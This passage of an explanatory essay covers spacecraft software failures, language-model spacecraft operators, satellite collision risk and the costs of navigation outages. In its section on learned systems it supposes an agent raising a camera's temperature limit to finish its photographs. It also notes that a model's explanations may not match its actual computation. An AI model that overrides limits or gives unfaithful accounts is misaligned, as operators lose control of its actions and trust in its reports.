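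SpaceNews reports that investigators thought controllers may have introduced the bad settings in an update after extending the boom, which changed how the satellite's weight was distributed. Flight software rarely runs its emergency responses, so a mistake in one can go unnoticed until an emergency. Lunar Trailblazer's own fault-management software contributed to its loss, which suggests that Hitomi was not an isolated case.

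### Two programs waiting for each other

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Engineers gave it goals, and it worked out the commands itself. One part made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans. Remote Agent was an older kind of AI that reasoned from models written by people and used no machine learning.

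Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. By 7 a.m. the next day it had met about 70% of its test objectives, and then it failed to switch off the probe's engine on schedule. The Executive had frozen, although the rest of the software and the probe itself were healthy. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault. Two tasks inside the Executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other:

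1. Task A checked whether a new signal had arrived. None had, so it prepared to go to sleep until one did.
2. In the instant between the check and the sleep, task B sent its signal.
3. Task A went to sleep anyway, having missed it.
4. Task B waited for a reply that only task A could send.

Programmers call this a deadlock. Each task followed its instructions and would have passed any test run on it alone. The fault appeared only if the signal arrived during a tiny gap, which had never happened in more than 300 hours of testing on one of the main ground systems.

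A different method, model checking, could have found the error. A model checker runs through every possible order of events in a simplified copy of a program. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues used one on part of the Executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the in-flight error. The code that froze in flight was in another part of the Executive, and programmers wrote it after the check had ended. The check took seconds of computing, but building the simplified copy took about 12 person-weeks, and the project had not set out to cover the whole program.

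*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team recovered. Ground controllers or the probe's ordinary flight software could shut Remote Agent down with a single command. The team first gathered information using the functions of Remote Agent that still worked, and controllers halted it at 4:10 p.m. (SpaceDaily, 1999). By late that afternoon, the team knew the cause. They wrote a fix but did not send it, because they had too little time to test it and thought a second deadlock was very unlikely. Three days after the freeze, Remote Agent ran again with the fault still in place and met its remaining objectives.

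Remote Agent's failure was the mildest of the five, although its software was the most ambitious. This was partly luck, since a probe coasting between planets can safely wait for hours. But the team had also planned for the possibility that Remote Agent would fail, whereas DART, which had comparable autonomy, could not be switched off.

### What learned systems could fix, and what they would add

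Some of the old errors seem avoidable with newer methods. An ordinary sanity check would have been enough for Schiaparelli, but recognising Hitomi's fault required judgement. Hitomi's power was falling, its temperatures had changed, and its star tracker kept reporting a direction consistent with both. A program trained on normal telemetry might have flagged this combination within one orbit, hours before the thrusters fired. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a University of Toronto thesis on spacecraft run by language models, describes a similar supervisory role. The model monitors the readings while conventional software flies the craft, and intervenes only if it detects a serious fault that cannot wait for mission control. Maranto considers this the least risky role a model could take.

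Other errors would remain after the change. A language model still runs inside ordinary software that passes its messages, and that software can deadlock. A controller trained in simulation also can't learn from conditions the simulation leaves out. ESA's engineers had modelled Schiaparelli's parachute too simply, and ispace had not simulated the right terrain. A learned controller trained in those simulators would have first encountered the swinging parachute or the crater rim during the real landing.

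Learned systems can also fail in ways that older ones did not. A language model may give a wrong answer in the same fluent, confident tone as a right one, so its wording gives an operator little warning. Conventional software can also be wrong without warning, as Hitomi's was, but engineers can at least look up the threshold that made it reject the stars.

Finding out why a learned system failed would be harder. When Remote Agent started to plan in flight, Nayak and colleagues noticed that its search took a different path from the one they had seen on the ground. This worried them until they traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that wasn't the same on the probe and the test system. Engineers can replay a neural network's inputs and get the same output, but the millions of weights that produced it don't contain a line of code to correct. A language model can write an explanation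 of its choice, but the explanation may not match the calculation that led to the command.

A language-model agent might also exceed its instructions. Remote Agent could combine only activities that its engineers had described in advance, but an agent with access to a spacecraft's full set of commands could find combinations that nobody had considered. In a hypothetical case, an agent told to finish a set of photographs before the next radio contact might raise the temperature limit that was about to shut off the camera. This would be another case of a wrong goal, because the instruction left out something the operators cared about. A sensible model would often fill in the missing part correctly, which is the main attraction of using one, but the operators would have no list of the cases in which it wouldn't.

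### Language models as spacecraft operators

Maranto built a prototype and tested it in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbits. The model had to run a basic version of a mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus, a harder version, and one with a goal it could not achieve. He found that the model planned worse as missions became more complex, and that better prompts and a careful choice of how much authority to give it helped.

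His thesis also ranks the risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, each of which he scored from 1 to 4 by his own judgement. The highest score, 16, went to a model that loses track of its work over a long mission and issues commands that no longer fit its objectives. Putting the craft in an unsafe state, wasting fuel and misreading the mission's objectives each scored 12. Radiation striking the processor scored only 4, because he gave it the lowest severity rating. That rating seems too low, since one flipped bit in a stored weight can corrupt every later answer, although he assumed that designers would add protection.

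These scores date from 2024. Language models can now stay on a task for far longer, so the top risk has probably shrunk. The risk from misread objectives may not have shrunk as much, because a more capable model can do more based on a misunderstanding before anyone notices.

In Maranto's design, flight software tests whether each of the model's commands is within an acceptable range, simulates the whole plan before running it, and can override the model if, say, a part overheats. This would stop many bad commands. But the simulation has to start from the spacecraft computer's estimates, even if they are wrong. Had DART checked its final approach this way, the simulation would have begun with the target 130 m away and receding, and the plan would have passed.

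The available tests barely measure how a model handles false position and speed data, which ruined DART, Hitomi and both landers. Another language-model agent took second place in the Kerbal Space Program Differential Games, a public contest in which programs steer simulated satellites near others that don't cooperate. But a game of this kind normally gives its players exact positions and speeds, so a good result shows only that a model can plan from correct data.

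There is even less evidence from real missions. In 2024 a language model ran aboard the International Space Station to show that it could help astronauts solve problems without sending large amounts of data to Earth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was believed to be the first use of generative AI in space. The model that planned two of Perseverance's drives in December 2025 worked on the ground, and engineers checked its routes before the rover moved. Neither model controlled a spacecraft, and nobody yet knows how a language model would handle a failing sensor during a real mission without people checking its decisions.

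### Would people do better?

Each of the five accidents involved a single uncrewed spacecraft, and nobody was hurt. The worst side effect was debris. US military trackers found 11 objects on Hitomi's path, two of which had burned up within a month. This damage falls far short of a catastrophe, and these cases can't show that autonomous software is likely to cause one.

People also lose spacecraft, sometimes by the same kind of mistake. In June 1998 the controllers of SOHO, a solar observatory, saw conflicting readings from two gyroscopes. They switched off the working one because they did not realise that the other had stopped spinning. SOHO tumbled and lost power, and engineers needed about three months to restore it to normal operation. The settings that turned Hitomi's slow rotation into a fatal one may also have been a human error. On a lander, signal delay usually means that software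 is the only possible means of control.

A fair comparison would need failure rates for people and software doing the same job. Investigation reports can't provide those rates because agencies write reports only after something has gone wrong, which leaves out the many times software pointed a satellite correctly. The cases are better evidence of how failures unfold than of how often they happen.

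These cases suggest that a person on the loop is a weak safeguard unless someone can recognise the fault and act on it within the time available. Human help saved the Remote Agent experiment, where the team had a working command link, hours to spare and a clear sign that something was wrong. DART's operators could see that something was wrong but had no way to send commands. Hitomi's operators had a link during each contact and data that showed the fault, but they lost the satellite because contacts lasted only about a quarter of an hour and the final spin-up began just after the last one ended. Responding in time is hard with one satellite, and an operator with thousands of satellites running the same faulty code would have to do it for all of them at once.

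## Collisions when many satellites lose control at once

When one satellite stops responding, others can steer around it. If thousands lost the ability to steer at once, some would eventually hit each other, and the fragments would threaten every other satellite at that height. A faulty update sent to a whole constellation could in principle cause this. No operator has lost control of a whole large constellation, so estimates of the consequences rely on calculations and a few milder incidents.

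### How satellites avoid one another

Ground radars track satellites and the larger pieces of debris, and a US military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, catalogues their orbits. Many operators also share files that predict where their own satellites will be over the next few days, including any planned engine burns. Computers compare these paths to find conjunctions, which are predicted close passes between two objects.

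The predictions are never exact, partly because drag from the thin upper air changes with the Sun's activity. Operators therefore calculate a probability of collision. If the error is equally large in every direction, it is roughly:

*P* = *A*/(2π*σ*²) × e^(−*d*²/2*σ*²)

Here *d* is the predicted miss distance and *σ* is the typical error in the prediction. *A* is the collision cross-section, the area around one satellite's centre that the other's centre must cross for the two to touch. With an area of 300 square metres and an error of 100 metres, the risk of collision is about 1 in 19,000 for a predicted miss of 300 metres and about 1 in 56 million for a predicted miss of 500 metres.

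The operator moves the satellite if the risk exceeds a threshold. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that its Starlink satellites move at 3 in 10 million, or about 1 in 3.3 million. In the example, a Starlink satellite would move to avoid the 300 m pass, but most others would not.

A satellite usually avoids a collision by making a tiny burn hours ahead. The burn slightly changes the satellite's speed and therefore how long each orbit takes, so the satellite reaches the crossing point earlier or later. Over several orbits, the shift along its path is about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. A change of 1 cm a second, made 12 hours ahead, moves the satellite about 1.3 km. Moving it that far with only ten minutes' warning would take a far stronger burn.

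Starlink satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives a total of 148,696 for the previous half-year and puts the annual total at more than three times that of 2024. Crowding is not the only thing that affects these counts. When they rose earlier, SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

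Nearly all of these passes would have been harmless without a manoeuvre. If the collision risk before each manoeuvre had been exactly 3 in 10 million, all 207,152 together would have prevented an average of about 0.06 collisions. Some of the risks were much larger, so the true figure is probably higher. The rarity of collisions is a problem for machine learning. If a company trained a program on its own records to save fuel, the program would score best by never dodging, because the records would include the fuel used by each manoeuvre but no collisions.

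### A bad update, bad data or a bad guess

By SpaceX's description, its avoidance system follows a written rule with a fixed risk threshold and some added distance limits. Machine-learning software could still supply inputs to such a rule, for example by forecasting drag or predicting what another operator's satellite will do. An error in those inputs could affect every satellite that used the software.

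The following two scenarios are conjecture. In the first, an operator trains a new model to forecast drag, using data from a quiet period of the Sun, and sends it to its whole constellation. The model works well for months, until a solar storm makes the upper atmosphere denser and every satellite makes the same kind of error in predicting its own path. Some satellites then maneuver to avoid harmless passes but not dangerous ones. In the second, a simpler fault might crash the flight computers and put all the satellites into safe mode, where they would typically stop avoiding collisions. Safe mode protects a single satellite, but it would be dangerous if thousands entered it together.

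The closest precedent for a fault of this breadth is the Starlink outage of 24 July 2025, when internet service failed worldwide for about 2.5 hours. According to *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, every region lost service at once, which pointed to a fault in the central software that assigns users to satellites and routes their traffic. Broken satellites would instead have caused gaps in service that moved across the Earth as the satellites passed overhead, repeating every 91 to 95 minutes. Starlink's head of engineering, Michael Nicolls, blamed a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network", TechCentral reported. An upgrade to computers on the ground apparently triggered the failure.

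The outage shows that one update can disable a service across an entire constellation within minutes, even at an experienced operator. The known fault was in the network that carries customers' data, and there is no public evidence that the satellites lost the ability to manoeuvre, so the outage doesn't show that such an update could stop satellites from avoiding collisions. There is also no public evidence that AI was involved.

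Bad data can hide a collision risk even if all the software works. In the earlier example, the error was 100 m and the risk was 1 in 19,000. If the other operator's file gave the error as 50 m, the formula would return a risk of about 1 in 3.4 billion, and no satellite would move. SpaceX complains that it receives files with unrealistically small error estimates, and files that predict that satellites in stable circular orbits will hit the ground. Software can easily reject an impossible path, but an error reported at half its true size looks normal. If many operators bought forecasts from the same AI service, one such mistake could hide the same conjunction from all of them.

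Two operators can also make matters worse by both moving their satellites. Suppose two satellites are due to reach the same point at the same time. If each operator's software treats the other satellite's course as fixed and delays its own by a tenth of a second, the two are again due to collide. Similar programs with the same data could easily produce matching maneuvers. The burns would rarely cancel exactly, and another check would usually reveal the new danger if hours remained. The risk is greatest if both satellites burn late and neither operator has shared its plan.

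A near miss in 2019 is sometimes cited as a warning about automated traffic in orbit. In late August, ESA and SpaceX discussed a coming close pass between Aeolus, ESA's wind-measuring satellite, and a Starlink satellite, and decided that the collision risk, then about 1 in 50,000, was too low to act on. Later tracking raised the estimate above 1 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's alert system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September, and the satellites passed safely. The case shows that a small software fault can remove one operator from a shared decision. People made the decisions and only Aeolus moved, so it isn't an example of two automated systems steering their satellites into each other.

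Operators can keep two satellites from both dodging at once by agreeing which one moves. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX typically lets that operator manoeuvre first and takes over closer to the pass, so it can still act if the other operator hasn't. Without such an agreement, Starlink satellites nearly always give way. Other satellites moved for them fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026. A machine-learning system at another company might learn this pattern and stop dodging Starlink satellites. That would save fuel, but if Starlink's software failed, neither satellite would move.

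Operators also need to be in contact to reach agreements, but SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their planned paths nor their contact details. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* reports that in late 2025 SpaceX described a near miss between a Starlink satellite and a newly launched Chinese one.

### The CRASH Clock

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the CRASH Clock. It is the expected time until the first catastrophic collision in low Earth orbit if all avoidance manoeuvres stopped and satellites could no longer control which way they faced.

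The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas:

1. A satellite with collision cross-section *A*, moving at speed *v* relative to the others, sweeps through a volume *Av* every second.
2. If there are *n* satellites per cubic kilometre, it meets *nAv* of them a second.
3. A region of volume *V* contains *nV* satellites, so together they have *n*²*AvV* meetings a second.
4. This counts each pair twice, once from each satellite's side, so the true rate is half as large.

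The collision rate is therefore:

rate = ½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*

Because the density is squared, doubling the number of satellites in the same space quadruples the number of collisions.

The most crowded region in June 2025 was a layer about 30 km thick around 550 km up, where most Starlink satellites flew. Thiele and colleagues put its density at 2 × 10⁻⁷ satellites per cubic kilometre. Its volume is about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ cubic kilometres, so it held about 3,600 satellites. For randomly oriented circular orbits, the average relative speed is four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km a second. A cross-section of 300 square metres is 3 × 10⁻⁴ square kilometres. Together, these give:

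rate = ½ × (2 × 10⁻⁷)² × (3 × 10⁻⁴) × 10 × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a second

That is 0.09 collisions a day, or one every 11 days on average. The revised paper gives the same two figures but lists the rate per second as 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is the value before halving.

An average of 11 days doesn't mean that the first collision would wait until day 11. If collisions happen independently at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of at least one within a time *t*, where *τ* is the average wait:

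chance = 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

In this layer, the chance of a collision reaches 50% after about 7.6 days. For all of low Earth orbit, Thiele and colleagues add up the collision rates at every height for every combination of satellites, rocket bodies and debris.

| Date of the orbits | First version | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 121 days | 164 days |
| June 2025 | 2.8 days | 5.5 days |
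| May 2026 | – | 2.5 days |

The revised method corrects the double counting of pairs, which affected only pairs of the same type of object. The correction would exactly double the Clock if every collision involved two objects of the same type, and the 2025 value almost doubled. The 2018 value rose by only about a third, which is consistent with the correction because debris hitting satellites made up more of the risk before the large constellations.

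Members of the same team published the May 2026 value in Stuff, a South African technology publication. Under the revised method, the expected time to a collision fell by more than half in under a year, from 5.5 days. The original figure of 2.8 days isn't a fair comparison because it predates the revision.

A Clock of 5.5 days means a 17% chance of a collision anywhere in low Earth orbit in the first day without control, and a Clock of 2.5 days means a 33% chance. Scientific American applied the 17% to the average satellite, which would imply many hundreds of collisions a day.

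The largest uncertainty is the cross-section. A Starlink V2 mini satellite is about 29 m long but thin, so two of them passing 10 m apart could touch or miss, depending on their orientation. Thiele and colleagues use a cross-section of about 300 square metres, the area of a circle with a 10 m radius, so the Clock measures the time to a possible collision. With a cross-section of 72 square metres, based on the average size of satellites, the Clock's value rises from 5.5 to about 23 days.

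The researchers also simulated the orbits in the catalogue directly, without drag, in steps as short as a thousandth of a second, and the results agreed with the formula. Aaron Rosengren, an aerospace engineer who didn't work on the paper, told Scientific American that "the exact number matters less than the trend". That seems right, because a drop from 164 days to a few days is far larger than the uncertainty in the cross-section.

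If the 2025 Starlink outage had stopped every satellite in low Earth orbit from manoeuvring for the same 2.5 hours, the chance of a collision would have been about 2%. A failure that took a week to fix would probably have led to a collision.

### A million satellites

The same formula gives a rough collision rate for a constellation the size of Starmind. If one million satellites were spread at random between 500 and 1,002 km up, a volume of about 3.2 × 10¹¹ cubic kilometres, their density would be 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per cubic kilometre, about 16 times that of the crowded Starlink layer in 2025. With a cross-section of 300 square metres and each pair counted once, there would be about 0.0047 collisions a second, or one every three to four minutes.

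The table shows how this result depends on the number and size of the satellites. The largest cross-section is a guess for satellites 70 m long, based on the rule for thin rods that gives about 10 m for a Starlink satellite.

| Satellites without control | 72 m² | 300 m² | 1,400 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 100 days | about 25 days | about 5 days |
| 100,000 | about 1 day | about 6 hours | about 1.3 hours |
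| 1,000,000 | about 15 minutes | about 3.6 minutes | about 46 seconds |

These starting rates are for a random swarm, which no operator would build. In a real constellation, satellites follow each other around a ring, and operators time the rings so that a satellite from one passes through a gap in another, which is called phasing. They also place groups of rings at different heights. This arrangement would still be in place when control failed, so the first collision could come much later than expected from the table.

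The satellites would then drift out of this pattern. If two satellites' orbits differ in height by just 10 m, one gains about 94 m on the other with every orbit, or about 1.4 km a day, which is enough to close a 20 km gap in two weeks. Differences in drag would speed this up at altitudes near 500 km, while satellites near 1,000 km would keep their order for longer. *Assessing and Minimizing Collisions in Satellite Mega-Constellations* (2020) simulated 90 days of Starlink's planned orbits and of a version designed to reduce close approaches. In both, close approaches followed a regular pattern that became less distinct as small forces disturbed the orbits.

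Good phasing therefore gives engineers time to restore control, probably days or weeks, though nobody has published a reliable figure for a million satellites. But faulty software that kept firing thrusters may be more dangerous than software that stopped working, because it could destroy the pattern much faster than drag would.

### From one collision to a cascade

The CRASH Clock covers only the time until the first collision. A Kessler cascade, in which collisions create debris faster than air drag removes it, takes decades to centuries. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais introduced the idea in a 1978 paper.

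A cascade works somewhat like an epidemic. It grows if the fragments from each collision cause, on average, more than one further collision before they fall out of orbit. That average, *R*, is roughly:

*R* = *F* × *n* × *A* × *v* × *T*

*F* is the number of fragments large enough to destroy a satellite, *T* is how long they stay up, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Take the Starlink layer at 550 km, and assume 100 such fragments, a cross-section of 30 square metres and five years in orbit. Each fragment then has a chance of about 1% of hitting a satellite, and *R* comes to 0.95. (The number of fragments and the cross-section are only plausible guesses, so the true value could easily be several times higher or lower.)

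In a more detailed analysis, which the CRASH Clock team cites in Stuff, Hugh Lewis and Kessler find that this layer is the only part of low Earth orbit below 800 km already above the runaway threshold. Debris this low falls out of orbit within a few years, but so many satellites fly at 550 km that fragments may hit one before then.

Even above the threshold, a cascade starts slowly. With *R* near 1, the fragments from one collision would cause about one more over the next several years. Operators would have time to respond, but not a comfortable amount. Radar teams typically need about 100 days to catalogue half of the debris from such a collision, and satellites can't dodge pieces too small to track. Low Earth orbit already contains more than a million untracked pieces that could be lethal to a satellite. The last collision between two satellites, in 2009, destroyed Iridium 33 and the defunct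 Cosmos 2251 at about 770 km, and some of the debris is still in orbit.

Height matters more if the constellation is larger. With a million satellites between 500 and 1,002 km, a fragment with the same 30-square-metre cross-section would hit one after about 34 years on average. At 500 km, air drag would usually bring it down first. Near 1,000 km, where debris can stay up for a thousand years or more, almost every such fragment would eventually hit something if the operator kept replacing its satellites and they didn't dodge. A long loss of control there could make a band of orbits unsafe for centuries.

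### How realistic is a total loss?

The CRASH Clock assumes that all satellites lose control, including those of rival companies and governments that use different software. A bad update would normally reach only one operator's satellites. If a random share *f* of all satellites lost control and the rest kept dodging, a collision between satellites would require both to have lost control, which is true of only *f*² of pairs. If 10% of satellites failed, these collisions would be 100 times rarer than in a total failure. This is a strong argument for testing an update on 1% of a constellation first, because a fault limited to that batch would make collisions within the constellation 10,000 times rarer than a fault in all of it.

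Starlink is a partial exception, because it has most of the active satellites and packs them closely together. In the June 2025 figures, the layer around 550 km accounts for about half of the collision rate for all of low Earth orbit. A failure confined to Starlink would therefore come closer to the worst case than one confined to any other operator.

Some causes of lost control, such as the major solar storm that Thiele and colleagues name, could affect many operators at once. The storm of May 2024 was a mild example, though it was the strongest in about 20 years. It increased drag and made it harder to predict where satellites would be. Thousands of satellites then fired their thrusters at about the same time to regain height, which was sensible for each one but made their positions even harder to predict. Operators kept control and no satellites collided. A much stronger storm could also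 damage electronics or disrupt radio links for days, and an attacker might try to cause a similar loss of control deliberately.

Automation also prevents collisions every day. No two satellites have collided since 2009, although nearly 20 times as many are now in orbit. The CRASH Clock team attributes this to careful design, avoidance manoeuvres and, to some extent, luck. Starlink alone makes more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day, too many for human controllers to handle. This is a strong argument for automation, but it also means that if the software failed, people could not take over and would have to repair it before satellites began to collide.

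How much time they would have depends on how many satellites companies actually launch. In November 2026 the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum (ICEF), an annual event hosted by the Japanese government, released a study of orbital data centres that urges companies and governments to "proceed with great caution". Its reasons include a growing risk of collisions and debris, according to *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Novelly, 2026). The study recommends waiting until people understand the risks better and can manage them. Its lead author, David Sandalow of Columbia University, told Novelly that any build-up should happen "slowly and with care".

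Caleb Henry of the research firm Quilty Space replied that companies may be requesting more satellites than they will launch so that they don't have to ask for more later. If he is right, the danger is much smaller, because a tenth as many satellites in the same space would have a hundredth as many collisions. But even 100,000 uncontrolled satellites in random positions would have a collision about every six hours, so the operator would depend on phasing to give it time to make a repair.

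## What losing satellites would do to life on Earth

The harm from losing satellites depends on which ones fail, how long they are out of service and what backups exist. Most research on this concerns navigation satellites and consists largely of estimates, because the world has never lost them all.

### Which satellites a collision could reach

Many imaging satellites fly at around 500 km, close to the altitude of Starlink satellites. Some weather satellites circle over the poles at about 800 km. Other weather satellites, along with many television and communications satellites, orbit at about 35,800 km, where an orbit takes a day and the satellite stays above one point on the equator.

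Navigation satellites fly in between. Satellites of the US Global Positioning System (GPS) take 12 hours to complete an orbit, according to O’Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*. Kepler's third law converts that time, *T*, into a distance from the Earth's centre:

*a* = (*GM* × *T*²/4π²)^(1/3) ≈ 26,600 km

GPS satellites orbit at an altitude of about 20,200 km. To climb that high, a fragment from a collision at 550 km would have to gain about 2 km a second, and most gain no more than a few hundred metres a second. Even a Kessler cascade in low orbit would therefore leave GPS working. Losing control of a large constellation there would mainly threaten satellite internet, imaging and the polar weather satellites.

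In April 2014, Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites broadcast wrong positions for about 11 hours after controllers sent bad orbit data to the whole constellation. In July 2019, a fault on the ground stopped Europe's Galileo navigation system for about a week. Few people noticed either failure, because most receivers could also use GPS. But a cyberattack or a war might disable several systems at once.

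### What would fail in the first hour, day and month

Each navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver measures how late each signal arrives and converts the delay into a distance, at 300 m per microsecond. It needs four satellites, three to fix its position and one to correct its own clock. Phone networks, power companies and stock exchanges use the corrected clock for timing.

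In an outage, satellite positioning stops at once, but timekeeping loses accuracy slowly because many sites have good clocks of their own. The table assumes that each service fails worldwide. Its last two rows are judgements because the main outage studies don't cover them.

| Service | First hour | First day | First month | Main backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, ports and ambulances | Satnavs fail and automatic cranes stop | Traffic jams and slower emergency response | Ports partly recover, but containers pile up | Maps, local knowledge, positions from Wi-Fi and phone masts |
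| Mobile phones | No change | Little change | Dropped calls and slow data, perhaps no service | Clocks at the masts |
| Power grids | No change | No change | Engineers take longer to find faults | Older monitoring equipment |
| Finance | No change | No change | Little change | Atomic clocks |
| Aviation | Crews switch instruments | Some delays | Less efficient routes | Radio beacons and onboard motion sensors |
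| Satellite communications | Ships and remote places lose their links | Aid teams lose contact where ground networks are down | Isolated communities stay cut off | Cables, phone masts, short-wave radio |
| Weather satellites | Forecasters lose sight of storms at sea | Forecasts start to worsen | Storm warnings come later | Balloons, radar, aircraft, buoys |

A clock can replace satellite timing only until it drifts too far. A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains about 0.9 microseconds a day. Some mobile networks need their masts synchronized to within about 1.5 microseconds, so that clock would be accurate enough for less than two days.

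O'Connor and colleagues interviewed telecoms experts, who expected few problems in the first 48 hours. Calls would then start to drop as people moved between masts. One expert thought mobile networks would stop completely after about two weeks, while several others expected voice and text to last the month. The study's forecast averages the opinions of only seven people, and it predates most 5G networks, which need even more precise timing.

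The same study found "no existential risk" to the US power grid, because utilities used satellite time mostly to diagnose problems afterwards and hardly at all to control the grid. The study estimated the extra power cuts at about 1.6 million customer-hours in a month, or roughly 40 seconds per customer. But the experts thought utilities might start using satellite time for live control within five to ten years, between 2024 and 2029, so the result may already be out of date.

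London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) looked at GPS disruptions around major US airports in 2022 and found that flight delays, diversions and cancellations stayed close to the annual average. These disruptions were local and short, however, so they provide little evidence of what would happen during a month without satellite navigation everywhere.

Ports and emergency services have weaker backups. In the UK government's estimate, *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, Flytkjær and Sabri (2023) expected automatic cranes to shut down with no alternative. GNSS is the general name for GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts. In one of the estimate's smaller scenarios, 24 hours of jamming at Dover leaves over 850 lorries in a queue more than 10 km long. In a briefing on the US study, O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) expected some ports to stop at first and then recover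 gradually.

Losing communications satellites would hurt fewer people than losing navigation ones, because nearly all international data travels through undersea cables. But when the control computers of one US satellite, Galaxy IV, failed in May 1998, about 80% of the country's pagers stopped working, including those of many doctors.

Losing weather satellites may endanger more lives. Europe's main forecasting centre reran its forecasts of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US coast in 2012, without data from polar satellites. Forecasts made four to five days ahead no longer showed the storm coming ashore in New Jersey. Before Cyclone Fani in 2019, India moved more than a million people to safety, and fewer than 100 people died. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. A satellite had spotted that storm too, but few people received a clear warning or had anywhere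 to shelter. Satellites are only one part of a warning system, but losing them in a bad storm season is probably the most direct way a satellite failure could kill thousands of people.

### What a navigation outage would cost

The two main studies used different methods. In work sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), O'Connor and colleagues used economic data and nearly 200 expert interviews to estimate losses in ten industries. They describe their total as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate that is probably too low. Flytkjær and Sabri, of the consultancy London Economics, combined published data with more than 20 interviews. They wrote their report in 2021 and based it on the 2019 economy.

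A position paper, Parolini (2026), in *GNSS The Hidden Load Bearer*, passes on newer US figures from the Brattle Group, another consultancy.

| Estimate | Country | Length of outage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Connor and colleagues | US | 30 days | $30 billion ($16–35 billion) |
| O’Connor and colleagues, in planting season | US | 30 days | $45 billion |
| Flytkjær and Sabri | UK | 1 day | £1.4 billion |
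| Flytkjær and Sabri | UK | 7 days | £7.6 billion |
| Brattle Group, in Parolini | US | 1 day | $1.6 billion |
| Brattle Group, in Parolini | US | 7 days | $12.2 billion |
| Brattle Group, in Parolini | US | 30 days | $58.2 billion |

Parolini considers the Brattle figures far too low and puts the global loss at $150–200 billion for 30 days. But the US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so scaling Brattle's US figure up to the whole world gives about $230 billion, which is more than Parolini's estimate.

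The US and UK estimates differ much more as shares of national output than as totals. The US loss of about $1 billion a day equals roughly 2% of the country's daily output in 2017, while the UK loss of £1.1 billion a day equals about 18% of daily output in 2019. *How bad would it be if GPS satellites were shot down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also notes a large gap after adjusting for the size of the two economies.

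Some of the gap comes from what each study counted. Emergency services make up 46% of the UK loss, and the US study left them out. Without them, the UK loss would still equal almost 10% of output. The UK figure also includes losses that national output doesn't measure, such as leisure time lost in traffic. Such losses made up £3.5 billion of the £5.2 billion total in an earlier UK study, from 2017, according to GeoConnexion's *Loss of GNSS services could cost UK £1bn daily says new report*. The 18% therefore doesn't mean the economy would shrink by that much.

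RNTF, a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, has also criticized the US study. It objects that the study valued GPS against a hypothetical world in which Loran, an older ground-based radio navigation system, had stayed in use and improved. This affects the study's estimate of the benefits of GPS more than its outage figure, which allows only for backups that exist now. But the study used the same comparison to choose most of the industries it covered, so it left out others that use GPS and would suffer if it failed.

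### The missing deaths

Neither headline figure is accompanied by an estimate of deaths. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate the cost of a slower emergency response based on extra staff and longer response times, and add £0.3 million for search and rescue at sea.

UK ambulance crews try to revive about 40,000 people a year after cardiac arrests outside hospital. Fewer than one in ten survive, which is at most about 75 people a week. Even if none of them survived during an outage, there would be fewer than 100 extra deaths a week from this cause. Strokes, fires and road accidents would add more, and as a rough estimate the total for a country of the UK's size might reach hundreds a week. Slower ambulances alone seem unlikely to kill tens of thousands.

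The studies also leave out most knock-on failures. Flytkjær and Sabri treat the outage as a standalone event in which backups work as planned. If phone masts lost both satellite time and mains power, for example, emergency calls could fail while ambulances were without satnav, and the harm could be much greater than that of the two failures added together.

### Could lost services alone cause a global catastrophe?

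Financial losses alone would take a long time to reach Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion mark. The world economy produces about $300 billion a day. If every country lost 2% of its output, as in the US estimate, losses would take more than four years to reach $10 trillion. At the UK's 18%, they would take about six months. These calculations assume that nobody adapts and that poor countries depend on satellites as much as rich ones, so the real times would be longer.

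Harm to millions of people would require four things to happen together:

1. Several satellite services fail at once across most of the world.
2. The backups fail too, or can't carry the load.
3. Operators need many months to restore service.
4. The failure spreads to food, power or public order.

Severe space weather is a plausible cause of simultaneous loss. Sadlier, who worked on the 2017 UK study, warns in Inside GNSS's *Answering the Call for a GNSS Back-up* that it could take out communications and weather satellites and the power supply along with navigation. Nobody has good figures for such an event. London Economics' *The Economic Impact of a Loss of Satcom* (2026), a study for ESA, models a week without any communications satellites, but assumes that all other satellites keep working and that service returns instantly.

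Backups seem to protect finance and aviation well, but not ports. Private companies may also underinvest in backups. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that backup clocks save companies too little to justify buying the protection the wider economy needs. Better backups cut the estimated UK loss by £1.2 billion between 2017 and 2021, and Flytkjær and Sabri think further measures could almost halve the remaining loss.

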